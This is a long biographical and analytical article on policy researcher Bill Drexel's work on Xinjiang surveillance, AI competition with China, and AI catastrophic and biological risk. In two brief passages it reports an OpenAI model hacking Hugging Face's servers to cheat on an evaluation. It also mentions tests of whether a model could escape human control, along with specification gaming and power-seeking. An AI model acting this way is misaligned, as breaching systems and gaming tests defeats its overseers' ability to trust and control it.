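# Bill Drexel's career and his writing on artificial intelligence and China

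## Who is Bill Drexel, and what led him to the Center for a New American Security?

Bill Drexel is an American policy researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), China and United States strategy. He is a senior fellow at Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington. According to its *Bill Drexel* profile, he works on US–India relations, AI competition with China, and technology in American grand strategy. In November 2026 he spoke at the institute's conference on AI and national security.

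Drexel did much of his writing on AI in his previous job at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute on national security that Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded in 2007. He worked in its Technology and National Security Program, which studies how AI, computer chips, biotechnology and other new technologies affect American power, and whose researchers recommend policy to the US government. Before joining the program, he had a background in political theory and humanitarian work and had spent a year studying Chinese state surveillance.

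### Education and fieldwork

Drexel took a BA in the humanities at Yale and an MPhil in political theory at Cambridge, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Kashgar Coerced* (2020), the notice for a talk he gave that July. He was a Fox Fellow at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi and later a Schwarzman Scholar on a master's programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Law & Liberty's *Bill Drexel* page dates these fellowships to 2016–17 and 2018–19. Neither source gives a year for the Yale or Cambridge degree, but he was probably at Cambridge in 2017–18, between the two fellowships.

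In 2020 the American Foreign Policy Council described Drexel as a researcher who had spent four years "at the intersection of religion and politics", working across East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East and Europe. He was not yet known as an AI specialist.

CNAS's *Bill Drexel* profile doesn't date his fieldwork. It says he drove a rescue boat during Libya's migration crisis, supported humanitarian data efforts "across wartime Ukraine", and worked on humanitarian innovation at the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency. The Ukraine work probably followed Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, which would put it shortly before or during his time at CNAS, but this is a guess based on the word "wartime".

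### *Kashgar Coerced*

The year in Beijing led to Drexel's first long work on AI and state power, *Kashgar Coerced* (Drexel, 2020). The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, published it on 3 June 2020. The report describes how the Chinese state rebuilt, commercialised and wired up Kashgar, an old Silk Road city in the western region of Xinjiang that Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, regard as the cradle of their culture. Drexel writes in the methodology section that he is using a pseudonym to protect himself and his sources, but the web version carries the name William Drexel, and within six weeks he was presenting the work in public as Bill Drexel.

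Drexel begins by describing the buildings of Kashgar's Old City, a dense mass of mud-brick courtyard houses that families had joined with tunnels, rooftop paths and rooms bridging the alleys. The area had 112 mosques, each serving 10 to 25 households. Only residents could move through it easily, which gave the community some insulation from the state. In 2009 the government announced that it would demolish and rebuild 85% of the area. It said the main reason was that the old houses were unsafe in an earthquake. Drexel lists ten motives that scholars and journalists have proposed, including earthquake safety, fear of terrorism, assimilation and profit, and concedes that nobody can separate them with certainty. He also notes that residents gained better plumbing and electricity, and that a small minority preferred their new apartments.

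Wider, tourist-friendly streets and a network of "convenience police stations" replaced the old alleys. Police at each station watch one grid square of about 500 people. Drawing on work by the scholars Tianyang Liu and Zhenjie Yuan, Drexel suggests that planners chose the new layout partly to make the area easier to watch.

Much of the surveillance was done without computers. Communist Party cadres pressed residents to confess their own misdeeds and report their neighbours'. When the two accounts differed, the accused came under suspicion and the accuser gained trust, so people had reason to incriminate themselves and distrust everyone else. From 2017 the Party sent more than a million "relatives" on compulsory homestays across Xinjiang to teach approved habits and look for signs of "extremism".

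On top of this human system Drexel describes four kinds of digital surveillance, a scheme he builds on the work of Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang:

- Biometric surveillance establishes who a person is. Health-check programmes collected DNA, iris scans, fingerprints, voice samples and images of faces. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision also advertised a tool that it claimed could pick out Uyghurs as a group by their physical features, without matching any individual's file.
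- Communicative surveillance covers what people say, read and write. Uyghurs had to install a phone app, Clean Net Guard, that monitored their activity, while AI systems transcribed and translated Uyghur speech in bulk and searched it for worrying material. The authorities could recover posts that people had deleted years earlier. Avoiding a monitored phone was itself suspicious.
- Behavioural surveillance looks for departures from routine. Unusual electricity use could trigger a report, as could leaving home too often by the back door or socializing too little with the neighbours.
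- Spatial surveillance tracks where people go, through street cameras, some with microphones and face recognition. It came first. Many Uyghurs noticed the cameras around 2008 and at first took them for a precaution against petty crime.

The authorities reported 36 million participants in the "Physicals for All" programme between 2016 and 2017, which is more than the region's population. The figure must include repeat visits or be exaggerated, so it cannot be used as a count of the people whose DNA the state holds.

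The four kinds matter most when combined, which the police do through a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). As Drexel explains it, a camera recognises a face, and the platform connects that sighting to the person's biometric file. It adds phone activity, recorded speech, household behaviour and the notes of informers and visiting cadres to the same file. When the record departs from what the system treats as normal, the platform alerts officers, who can investigate at once. Even someone who has committed no crime becomes "pre-criminal" if the platform rates them as likely enough to offend, and the police may question or punish them on that basis. Nobody outside the system knows exactly what raises the rating, so people have to think about every small action.

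A "smart city" feeds data from sensors into transport, energy or health services so that they run better for residents. Drexel argues that Kashgar already works this way, but to control residents rather than serve them. Uyghurs queue at checkpoints while Han Chinese, the country's majority ethnic group, pass through "green lanes" beside them, and software determines who may enter which district. Because coercion is now built into the streets, checkpoints and cameras, he calls Kashgar something like a "malicious city", which is the report's most distinctive idea. Unlike control in a prison, this control reaches into prayer, shopping and family visits, in the place that means most to the people subjected to it.

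The phrase is vivid, but it claims more than the evidence about planning supports. "Malicious" implies intent, yet Drexel accepts in his conclusion that many of the changes were unplanned and uncoordinated, and that tourists, settlers and investors with different aims drove some of them. His case is stronger as a claim about effects. Whatever the intent, the rebuilt streets made surveillance easier, and that surveillance sustained the forced-labour programmes and the staged tourist culture.

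He reports a few specific observations of his own. In the small prayer room of the Id Kah mosque, the city's largest, he counted more than 20 cameras pointing at the spot where worshippers prostrate themselves. This was far more than a room of that size needed for surveillance, and he inferred that the main purpose was to intimidate. In October 2018 he also got into Kozichi Yarbeshi, the last neighbourhood with the traditional architecture, after dark. Locals had told him to expect a lively night market, but he found padlocked doors with large spray-painted crosses, missing electrical boxes and no people. He thought the authorities had probably forced the residents into camps. The scene is good evidence of a recent eviction, but it does not show where the residents went.

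Drexel acknowledges that his fieldwork was limited. He made one short visit to Xinjiang in the autumn of 2018, and he speaks neither Uyghur nor Chinese, so he depended on a translator who also used a pseudonym. He spoke informally with locals and tourists, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project helped him interview several Uyghurs from Kashgar who now live abroad. He probably couldn't have done much better, because talking to a foreign researcher put people in danger. Still, the sample is small, and part of it came through an organisation that campaigns for Uyghur rights.

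The account of digital surveillance is also largely second-hand. Of the 23 notes in that chapter, 13 cite Byler and four cite Human Rights Watch, which had reverse-engineered a police app connected to IJOP. Every note on communications cites Byler, and every note on behaviour cites Human Rights Watch. Both were sensible sources because they had done original research, but the report is not independent confirmation of their work. It also gives no figures for how many people IJOP flagged or how often it flagged them wrongly, so it cannot show how well the system predicts anything.

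Press coverage also did little to verify the findings. Radio Free Asia's *Kashgar’s Old City Destruction Emblematic of Beijing’s Cultural Campaign Against Uyghurs* attributed them to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, without naming Drexel, and supported them with the broadcaster's own finding that the authorities had torn down at least 5,000 mosques in three months. Drexel had taken his figure of 5,000 from Radio Free Asia.

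The recommendations at the end point towards his later career. They include shutting down IJOP and deleting its data, sanctioning the officials responsible, and using export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) to keep China's government and the companies that assist it from obtaining tools of repression. Drexel also warns that the tools used in Kashgar are not unique to China and that many outsiders are complicit, some of whom he wrote about in his next job.

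### At the American Enterprise Institute

By August 2021 Drexel was a research assistant at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right research institute in Washington, where he worked on Indo-Pacific affairs. The *Bill Drexel* page on Lawfare, a law and national security site to which he contributed, lists him as a research associate, as does Law & Liberty.

His main statement on AI from this period is *Pull US AI Research Out of China*, an opinion article published in Defense One in August 2021. He wrote it with Klon Kitchen, a senior fellow at AEI who had spent 15 years in US intelligence. They wrote shortly after the Biden administration and its allies had blamed China for a large hack of Microsoft's Exchange email software. They argued that Washington was talking about cyber defence while ignoring the help that American companies gave China by running AI laboratories there.

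Chinese law obliges technology companies to hand over data and report any security flaws they find, so Drexel and Kitchen assume that the Communist Party can see whatever a laboratory in China produces. They argue that this access is valuable because American companies hold most of the best knowledge in advanced AI and because AI is "dual-use", meaning that the same methods serve civilian and military ends. Even a laboratory that does harmless research trains people and builds an industry that the Chinese military can draw on.

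To show the scale of the problem, Drexel and Kitchen cite Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that 10% of the combined AI laboratories of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China at the end of 2020. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was the company's largest outside the United States. In 2018 its researchers had published work with China's military-run National University of Defense Technology, and Drexel and Kitchen considered that work plainly useful for surveillance and censorship. Defense One updated the article on 11 August with information from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told Congress that May that the company's centre in China had closed. Drexel and Kitchen replied that nobody else had confirmed this and that the centre had in any case run for nearly three years.

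The article returns to Xinjiang to discuss American suppliers. It names Intel chips that were probably used to monitor camps and forced labour, and Thermo Fisher DNA sequencing kits that the authorities used on Uyghurs. Besides withdrawing the laboratories, it suggests two laws. One would require technology companies in China to give detailed assurances that the state cannot exploit their staff, data and research for hacking or repression. The other would bar any company that contracts with the Chinese government from also working for the US government.

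The Microsoft collaboration is the best evidence in the piece, since it connects a named laboratory to a military university. The link to hacking, which is supposed to make the matter urgent, is less well supported. Drexel and Kitchen give no case in which research from one of these laboratories helped a Chinese cyberattack, and the 10% figure counts laboratories, which reveals little about how much important work they did. They also don't address an obvious objection. If Microsoft closed its Beijing laboratory, many of its researchers would presumably take jobs at Chinese companies, and the United States would lose both their work and its view of what they were doing. Closing the laboratory may still be worthwhile despite that loss.

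Law & Liberty, an online magazine of political thought, also published two of his essays on broader subjects, one of them in December 2021. In one he distinguished the illiberalism of China and India from the populism that scholars study elsewhere. In the other he considered how the ideals of American universities might shape other countries.

### CNAS and Hudson

Drexel was an associate fellow at CNAS by May 2023, when he and his colleague Hannah Kelley published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the danger of AI accidents in China. He later became a fellow, and in 2024 he wrote reports there on AI catastrophes and on AI and biological risks. None of the profiles gives the date or his reasons for joining CNAS, but his interests clearly fit the program, which works on US policy. By the end of 2021, his focus had shifted from how the Chinese state used AI to how Washington should respond.

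CNAS still has a page that describes him as a fellow, but it is out of date. Its most recent items concern the Biden administration's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI and Donald Trump's AI strategy. An older copy of Hudson Institute's *Bill Drexel* profile gives his title there as fellow and lists only one event, held on 15 July 2025. It has none of the autumn events on the current version, so he had very probably joined Hudson by that autumn. Hudson promoted him to senior fellow some time after that copy and before the end of 2026.

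## Why did Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that AI accidents are most dangerous in China?

In their May 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe," Drexel and Kelley argued that China combines a high tolerance for technological risk with a government that hides disasters and handles them badly.

Kelley was then a research assistant at CNAS. According to CNAS's *Hannah Kelley* page, she worked on US technology strategy and international cooperation on responsible technology use, and helped launch and run a biotechnology task force. She has since left CNAS.

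The essay begins with the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. During the Cold War people worried most about nuclear weapons, but the era's worst nuclear disaster was an accident at an obscure power plant, and Soviet officials made it worse. Drexel and Kelley feared that the worst AI disaster would also be an accident, while people worried about other dangers. They thought autonomous weapons and surveillance in Xinjiang, the subject of *Kashgar Coerced*, deserved the attention they were getting, but that accidents deserved as much.

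### The argument

Drexel and Kelley concluded that even limited systems, not just superhuman AI, could cause large disasters once people connected them to markets, power grids or laboratories. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms reacting to one another temporarily wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Russia's 2017 NotPetya cyberattack on Ukraine spread to computers around the world. In 2022, drug researchers used a fairly simple AI system to come up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours.

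Drexel and Kelley expect such accidents to be worst in China partly because of attitudes toward AI's risks. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 35% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with nearly four in five Chinese respondents. They add that Chinese technology companies still take pride in moving fast and breaking things, and they quote the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee, who said China's government would live with risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

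Drexel and Kelley attribute this optimism to censorship. When a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, the news spread and state legislators began work on new safety rules. In China, they argue, the state suppresses coverage and falsifies death tolls, so the public cannot demand change and officials don't have to learn anything. They call the result "disaster amnesia". Even scandals that became public, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, led in their view to scapegoating and little lasting reform.

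Drexel and Kelley think China's ambition adds to the danger. Many theorists fear that competition over AI will push every country to cut corners on safety, and Drexel and Kelley think this pressure is greater on countries trying to catch up, which usually accept more risk than the leader. Their examples of Chinese haste include the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialise, in which an estimated 30 million people starved. They also cite a rush into commercial satellite launches that ended with a rocket hitting a town in 1996.

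Finally, Drexel and Kelley argue that when something goes wrong in China, local officials hide it while the problem grows, because reporting bad news risks their careers. China covered up the 2002 outbreak of SARS for about four months, and the disease killed 774 people worldwide. The government then spent $850 million on health mechanisms meant to prevent another cover-up. Even so, it did not admit that COVID-19 spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in December 2019 and after seven million people had left Wuhan.

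### What they proposed

Drexel and Kelley ask Washington and American industry to restrict the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. They also recommend that American diplomats promote global safety standards, and that the United States monitor advanced AI laboratories worldwide for safety problems and plan for failures that might cross borders. They note that the United States already monitors Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations for accident risks.

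They explained their priorities in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (undated, probably summer 2023). Drexel wanted strong international norms but did not expect China to follow them without solid verification, which might come too late. He therefore put more weight on finding ways to monitor dangerous work in Chinese laboratories. He also supported limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities and called the existing chip restrictions "a step in that direction", but warned that nothing was foolproof.

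Kelley had more hope for norms. She said that even if some countries ignored them, they would give others a concrete standard for judging behaviour. She wanted democracies to write the norms and share what they learned from their own mistakes. She also clarified the argument about culture, saying that optimism was dangerous in China because it came from a loose safety culture and a habit of burying failures, not because optimism was dangerous by itself.

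Neither explained how the monitoring would work. A reactor or a rocket launch is visible from outside, but a dangerous AI experiment may look like any other job in a data centre. Monitoring would probably depend on human sources, intercepted communications or the laboratories' cooperation.

The chip limits are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If countries that are behind take more risks, keeping China behind could make its developers more reckless. But it would also leave them with weaker systems, which should make any accident smaller. The essay gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

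### From trains and viruses to AI

Drexel and Kelley acknowledged that China's AI drive had "not yet produced any crises", so they reasoned by analogy from other fields. The analogy is better in some places than others.

Drexel and Kelley's most persuasive evidence is about crisis management. Officials suppressed early warnings about SARS, COVID-19 and the spread of HIV through contaminated blood in the 1990s, though these were different emergencies under different leaders. The same habit would matter a great deal if an AI system helped to create a pathogen, or if a fault spread slowly through many companies, but less in an event like the flash crash, which would be over before anyone could hide it.

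The evidence that accidents are more likely to start in China is weaker. The essay lists Chinese failures but gives no accident rates for either country. The Great Leap Forward was a political campaign, so it is a poor guide to how engineers test software. None of the three examples of dangerous computing comes from China. Drexel and Kelley mention surveys of attitudes among engineers at American AI laboratories but none of Chinese engineers, and a poll of the general public is a poor substitute.

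Chinese opinion about AI has also become less uniformly optimistic. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a sharp rise over two years in fears that AI will displace workers. But fear of losing a job is different from fear of a catastrophic accident, and the essay still has a point about the latter. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that many people in China see AI doomsday warnings as remote and Western. It suggested that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. These powers would be a real advantage in an emergency, but only if someone told China's leaders in time, and Drexel and Kelley doubt that anyone would.

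Evidence for the claim about challengers is mixed. Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) found that Chinese leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared. They grew more confident in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and showed that China could compete at the frontier, and they promised new and better AI laws. This shift fits the claim, but the leaders also encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster, so catching up did not make them more cautious in every area.

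American companies have not stayed cautious either, even though they lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. This looks more like the general race to the bottom that other theorists feared than a problem specific to the country that is behind.

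### Two objections: China regulates AI, and China lags

Drexel and Kelley consider two objections to their argument. One is that China has been comparatively willing to regulate AI. They reply that many of its rules exist to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western firms, and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

This was a fair description of the early rules. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that China's first two AI regulations required safety evaluations of algorithms, but mainly to stop politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes official promises of AI safety hard to interpret. Still, the reply risked dismissing the rules too quickly. That July, Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned against treating Chinese AI regulations as meaningless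 because the Communist Party can ignore them. Its report is probably the one on Chinese AI governance that Drexel recommended in the interview.

Sheehan found that concern about AI safety had grown in China by 2024. Senior Chinese scientists were warning about catastrophic risks, and in July of that year the Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The call appeared beside passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, so it was evidently about more than censorship. But China's leading AI companies still published little safety research.

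In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the government institutes that test advanced models in Britain and the United States. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models. They thought its leading experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government cared more about economic growth and a place in international discussions.

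The regulations have since gone well beyond censorship. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan calls them the most extensive and detailed in the world. They include mandatory registration and testing of models, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A government framework released in September 2026 explicitly covers the risk that people lose control of AI.

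Companies have been slower. The research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result, and nine of those had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders cannot check them.

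Since that count ended, several of these companies have done more. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to examine whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced its newest model's hacking ability. These are real improvements, but they are only weeks old and may not last. The state-linked research institute CAICT, for example, included power-seeking by models in its first safety benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an update a year later reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

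Drexel and Kelley also answer the objection that China's systems are less dangerous because China trails the United States. They say that developers can steal, copy or modify advanced models and strip out their safety features, and that Chinese companies are very good at adapting other people's technology.

The gap has since narrowed enough to weaken the objection even without that reply. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was probably the world's best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and alter) when it came out. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

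This also changes where an accident might happen. Drexel and Kelley worried about Chinese developers stripping the safeguards from American models. Now someone in the United States can strip the safeguards from a Chinese model, and the Chinese government's skill at handling emergencies would be of little help if that caused an accident there.

### Incidents and grades

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 come from the United States, where the leading developers publish a good deal about their models' failures. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that in July an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry.

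The number of known incidents depends on how many occur and how many become public. American companies have the strongest models, which can do more damage, and they disclose more, so they could top the list even if they were more careful than their Chinese rivals. Their lead therefore doesn't show that American AI is more dangerous. A short Chinese list could mean that little has gone wrong, or that companies and officials have kept quiet. Drexel and Kelley expect silence after an accident, but a country with no accidents would also have none to report, so the lack of reports is not evidence for or against their theory.

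The Future of Life Institute's grades avoid part of this problem because they cover companies' precautions as well as their accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and China's Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. America's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The best American companies were clearly ahead, but Z.ai and Alibaba beat xAI, and the institute called inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one. Companies get credit for openness, however, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's survey, so the grades may understate work done in private.

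### Exporting AI, and a dispute over safety standards

Drexel and Kelley wrote about China again in November 2023, in a *Politico Magazine* article titled "Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World". On a *Politico* podcast the same day (CNAS, *How China is beating the U.S. at AI*, 2023), they argued that China was ahead in exporting AI, even if the United States led in developing it. If they were also right about safety, those exports could spread the risk of accidents to other countries.

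Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, criticise the *Politico* article in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to lower the standards for military AI. Engineers of nuclear plants and weapons must show that a system meets a fixed limit on risk in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have replaced this with loose tests of what a model can do in general. They cite the *Politico* article and an opinion piece co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as examples of the arms-race reasoning behind this change. They do not say which of Drexel and Kelley's claims they mean.

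The charge does not fit the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Khlaaf and Myers West do not cite. In it, Drexel and Kelley write that the United States faces "a high risk of costly failures" because it pioneers new AI capabilities, and they urge American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety efforts. They never suggest relaxing a standard to beat China.

Even so, they give American safety a few sentences and direct most of their specific proposals at China. A reader who accepts that Chinese laboratories are the most dangerous could easily decide that the United States must stay ahead of them whatever the risk. Sheehan warns that if neither government knows what precautions the other is taking, each will assume the other is racing recklessly. That is another reason to adopt Drexel and Kelley's idea of monitoring Chinese laboratories, since Washington could learn where China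 is being careful as well as where it is not.

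## What did Drexel and Caleb Withers conclude about AI catastrophes and biological risks?

In two CNAS reports from the summer of 2024, Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers concluded that AI had not yet made catastrophes much more likely but soon might, and that the US government should prepare in the meantime. *Catalyzing Crisis*, published in June, covers AI catastrophes in general. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, published in August, applies the same framework to biology.

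Withers works on advanced AI and national security, including AI's effects on biological and cyber threats, according to CNAS's *Caleb Withers* page. He was previously a policy analyst for several New Zealand government departments and has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University. He was a research assistant at CNAS in June 2024 and is now a research associate. Neither he nor Drexel has a degree in biology, and they present *Catalyzing Crisis* as a distillation of other people's research. In the acknowledgements, they thank Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of work on catastrophic risks, for its support.

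### What counts as a catastrophe

Drexel and Withers thought national security officials were missing an important class of AI dangers, such as a bioterrorist attack, a nationwide financial meltdown or an unintended nuclear exchange. These dangers fell outside the public debate about AI, which had split between the harms that existing systems already cause, such as discrimination, and the possibility that future AI could wipe out humanity. People also used "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, so disputes about extinction made nearer dangers harder to discuss.

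Drexel and Withers rank crises by how much they strain governments. An emergency needs a local response, and a disaster needs a regional one. A catastrophe causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage. It needs a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first either cannot manage it or mismanages it. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

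This definition is practical for officials because they can use it to work out who would have to respond. The label also depends on a government's competence, so the same outbreak could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another. The definition fits badly when the state itself does the harm. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay (2023), Drexel and Kelley wrote that Beijing's use of AI against the Uyghurs "already amounts to a catastrophe", but no overwhelmed government was trying to stop it.

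Drexel and Withers prioritized catastrophes over extinction because catastrophes are less speculative, the AI capabilities that could cause them are closer, and many are versions of threats that Washington already takes seriously, such as nuclear escalation. But they did not think the AI of 2024 had clearly changed the risk of catastrophe in any single field. They saw this as good news, because government and industry could still shape how banks, armies and laboratories adopted the technology.

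### Four dimensions of risk

Drexel and Withers do not try to predict particular catastrophes, which will depend on where people put AI to use. They sort the causes into four "dimensions" instead:

- **New capabilities** are dangerous things that AI helps people do, such as producing biological weapons faster. Some capabilities are "latent", meaning that a model has them before anyone discovers them.
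- **Technical safety challenges** are failures of the AI system itself. In "specification gaming", for example, a system meets the literal goal that its designers set while defeating their purpose.
- **Integrating AI into complex systems** creates risks through the people and machines around it. One is "automation bias", the tendency to accept what a machine reports even when other evidence contradicts it. This would be especially dangerous in nuclear command.
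- **Conditions of AI development** are the pressures on the people who build it. Companies or countries in a race may cut back on safety work, for instance.

They expect the worst outcomes when several of these causes combine. A fault in a trading system may do little harm if staff catch it, but it could do a great deal if the company had rushed its testing, the staff had stopped checking and other companies' systems reacted within milliseconds. AI could also make a crisis harder to manage by filling public discussion with false information.

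The scheme is useful because it draws attention to organisations as well as software. But it lists 22 issues without ranking them, so an official with a limited budget would not know where to start. Some of the issues have also become much more concrete since 2024. The scheme listed "loss of control" as one of six technical challenges that year, and two years later an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test.

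### What they recommended

Drexel and Withers asked companies, officials and journalists to stop using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They wanted the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, among others, to study what could go wrong as AI enters fields such as finance, biosecurity and nuclear command. They also called for better testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. They said the U.S. government should make the country more resilient to AI catastrophes that begin abroad and work with allies on preventive measures, as it had on norms for autonomous weapons.

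These modest proposals consist mostly of studying, testing and planning, and none would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The proposed agency studies were meant to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Drexel and Withers warned officials not to focus so heavily on worst cases that they hindered a technology the two considered strategically indispensable. They also argued that safety would help the United States compete, because a serious incident could turn the public against AI and slow its development. Khlaaf and Myers West, who criticise Drexel's earlier writing on competition with China, offer some historical support for this argument. They point out that the United States developed its formal limits on risk for dangerous technologies during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and still kept its lead.

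### What the report adds on China

Drexel and Withers call the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. Most of their reasoning comes from Drexel's 2023 essay with Kelley. They add that China's research funding encourages risky approaches, and they extend the list of worrying precedents to biotechnology and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. They also acknowledge some early signs of concern in China about AI safety.

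The new precedents are still analogies, and the executive summary gives no numerical estimate of the likelihood. The conclusion also depends partly on how a catastrophe is defined. If mismanagement helps to turn an accident into a catastrophe, a government that handles crises badly will have more catastrophes even if its laboratories have no more accidents than anyone else's. That is a reason to worry about China, but it does not imply that Chinese developers are more careless.

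Chinese policy has since moved closer to the report's concerns. In September 2025, China released a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment called it a significant evolution that gives regulators a way to grade risks, although it is not binding.

### How readers responded

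The published responses mostly show people using the reports rather than seriously criticizing them. The Homeland Security Digital Library's summary, *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*, repeats the claim about China without assessing it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made a recording of the biological report for its students, titled *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*.

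Their intended audience has become more worried. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of national security experts, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Nothing connects the result to Drexel and Withers. Still, it suggests that these experts no longer overlook catastrophic risk, and that many see a harder choice between safety and leadership than Drexel and Withers did in their 2024 report.

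### The biological report

Drexel and Withers found that AI could in theory increase biological risks enormously, but that its effects "to date" had been "marginal". In its press release, CNAS (2024) called the threat of AI-powered biological catastrophe "largely speculative". Drexel and Withers had set out to assess alarming claims by politicians and AI executives. In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack. Kamala Harris, then vice president, warned that AI-designed weapons could threaten humanity's existence.

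Drexel and Withers start with the biological risks that exist without AI. Policymakers have tended to underrate the risk of accidents in well-intentioned research. States, above all the Soviet Union, have run large biological weapons programmes, but states are unlikely to mount a large attack soon because the weapons are so hard to control. Terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly tried to use them, with limited success. Jeff Alstott, a former technology director at the National Security Council, told the Senate in 2023 that classified records contained some fairly recent "close-ish calls".

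Experts disagree about how hard such an attack would be. Some stress the many practical obstacles and the lack of a major attack in recent decades, while others point to experiments suggesting that the obstacles are becoming easier to overcome. Experts agree more widely that American defences could not cope with a large outbreak of any origin, so much of the report's advice is worth following even if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

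Drexel and Withers' most pressing concern was that foundation models would help terrorists and other non-state groups acquire dangerous biological agents, especially by helping them work out why an attempt had failed. They considered it more speculative that AI would help advanced actors design weapons to affect particular populations or places. If that became possible, states would lose one of their main reasons for not using biological weapons.

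The other dimensions from *Catalyzing Crisis* also appear here. A chatbot's safeguards might fail to block hazardous information. Automated laboratories could have the usual problems of automation while reducing the need for skilled staff. Companies and countries might also put speed before safety, a risk that Drexel and Withers again thought most acute in China.

They called it "a fool's errand" to predict when any of this would happen, and named four developments for governments to watch:

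- how well foundation models can guide people through advanced biological work
- how far automation and "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, reduce the need for expertise
- research into how people's genes affect their vulnerability to infectious disease, a subject close to the genetic questions that Drexel later raised in *Promethean Rivalry*
- progress in engineering viruses precisely

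This is more useful than a forecast because officials can check each development as it happens. But Drexel and Withers set no threshold for government action in the summary, which makes it easy for a government to wait too long.

### The safeguards, two years later

The first safeguard on their list was stronger screening of customers and orders by cloud labs and companies that make synthetic DNA. This would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. The United States has only partly done this. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, federal frameworks have improved screening for government-funded research but do not bind all private suppliers, so an attacker could look for one with weak screening.

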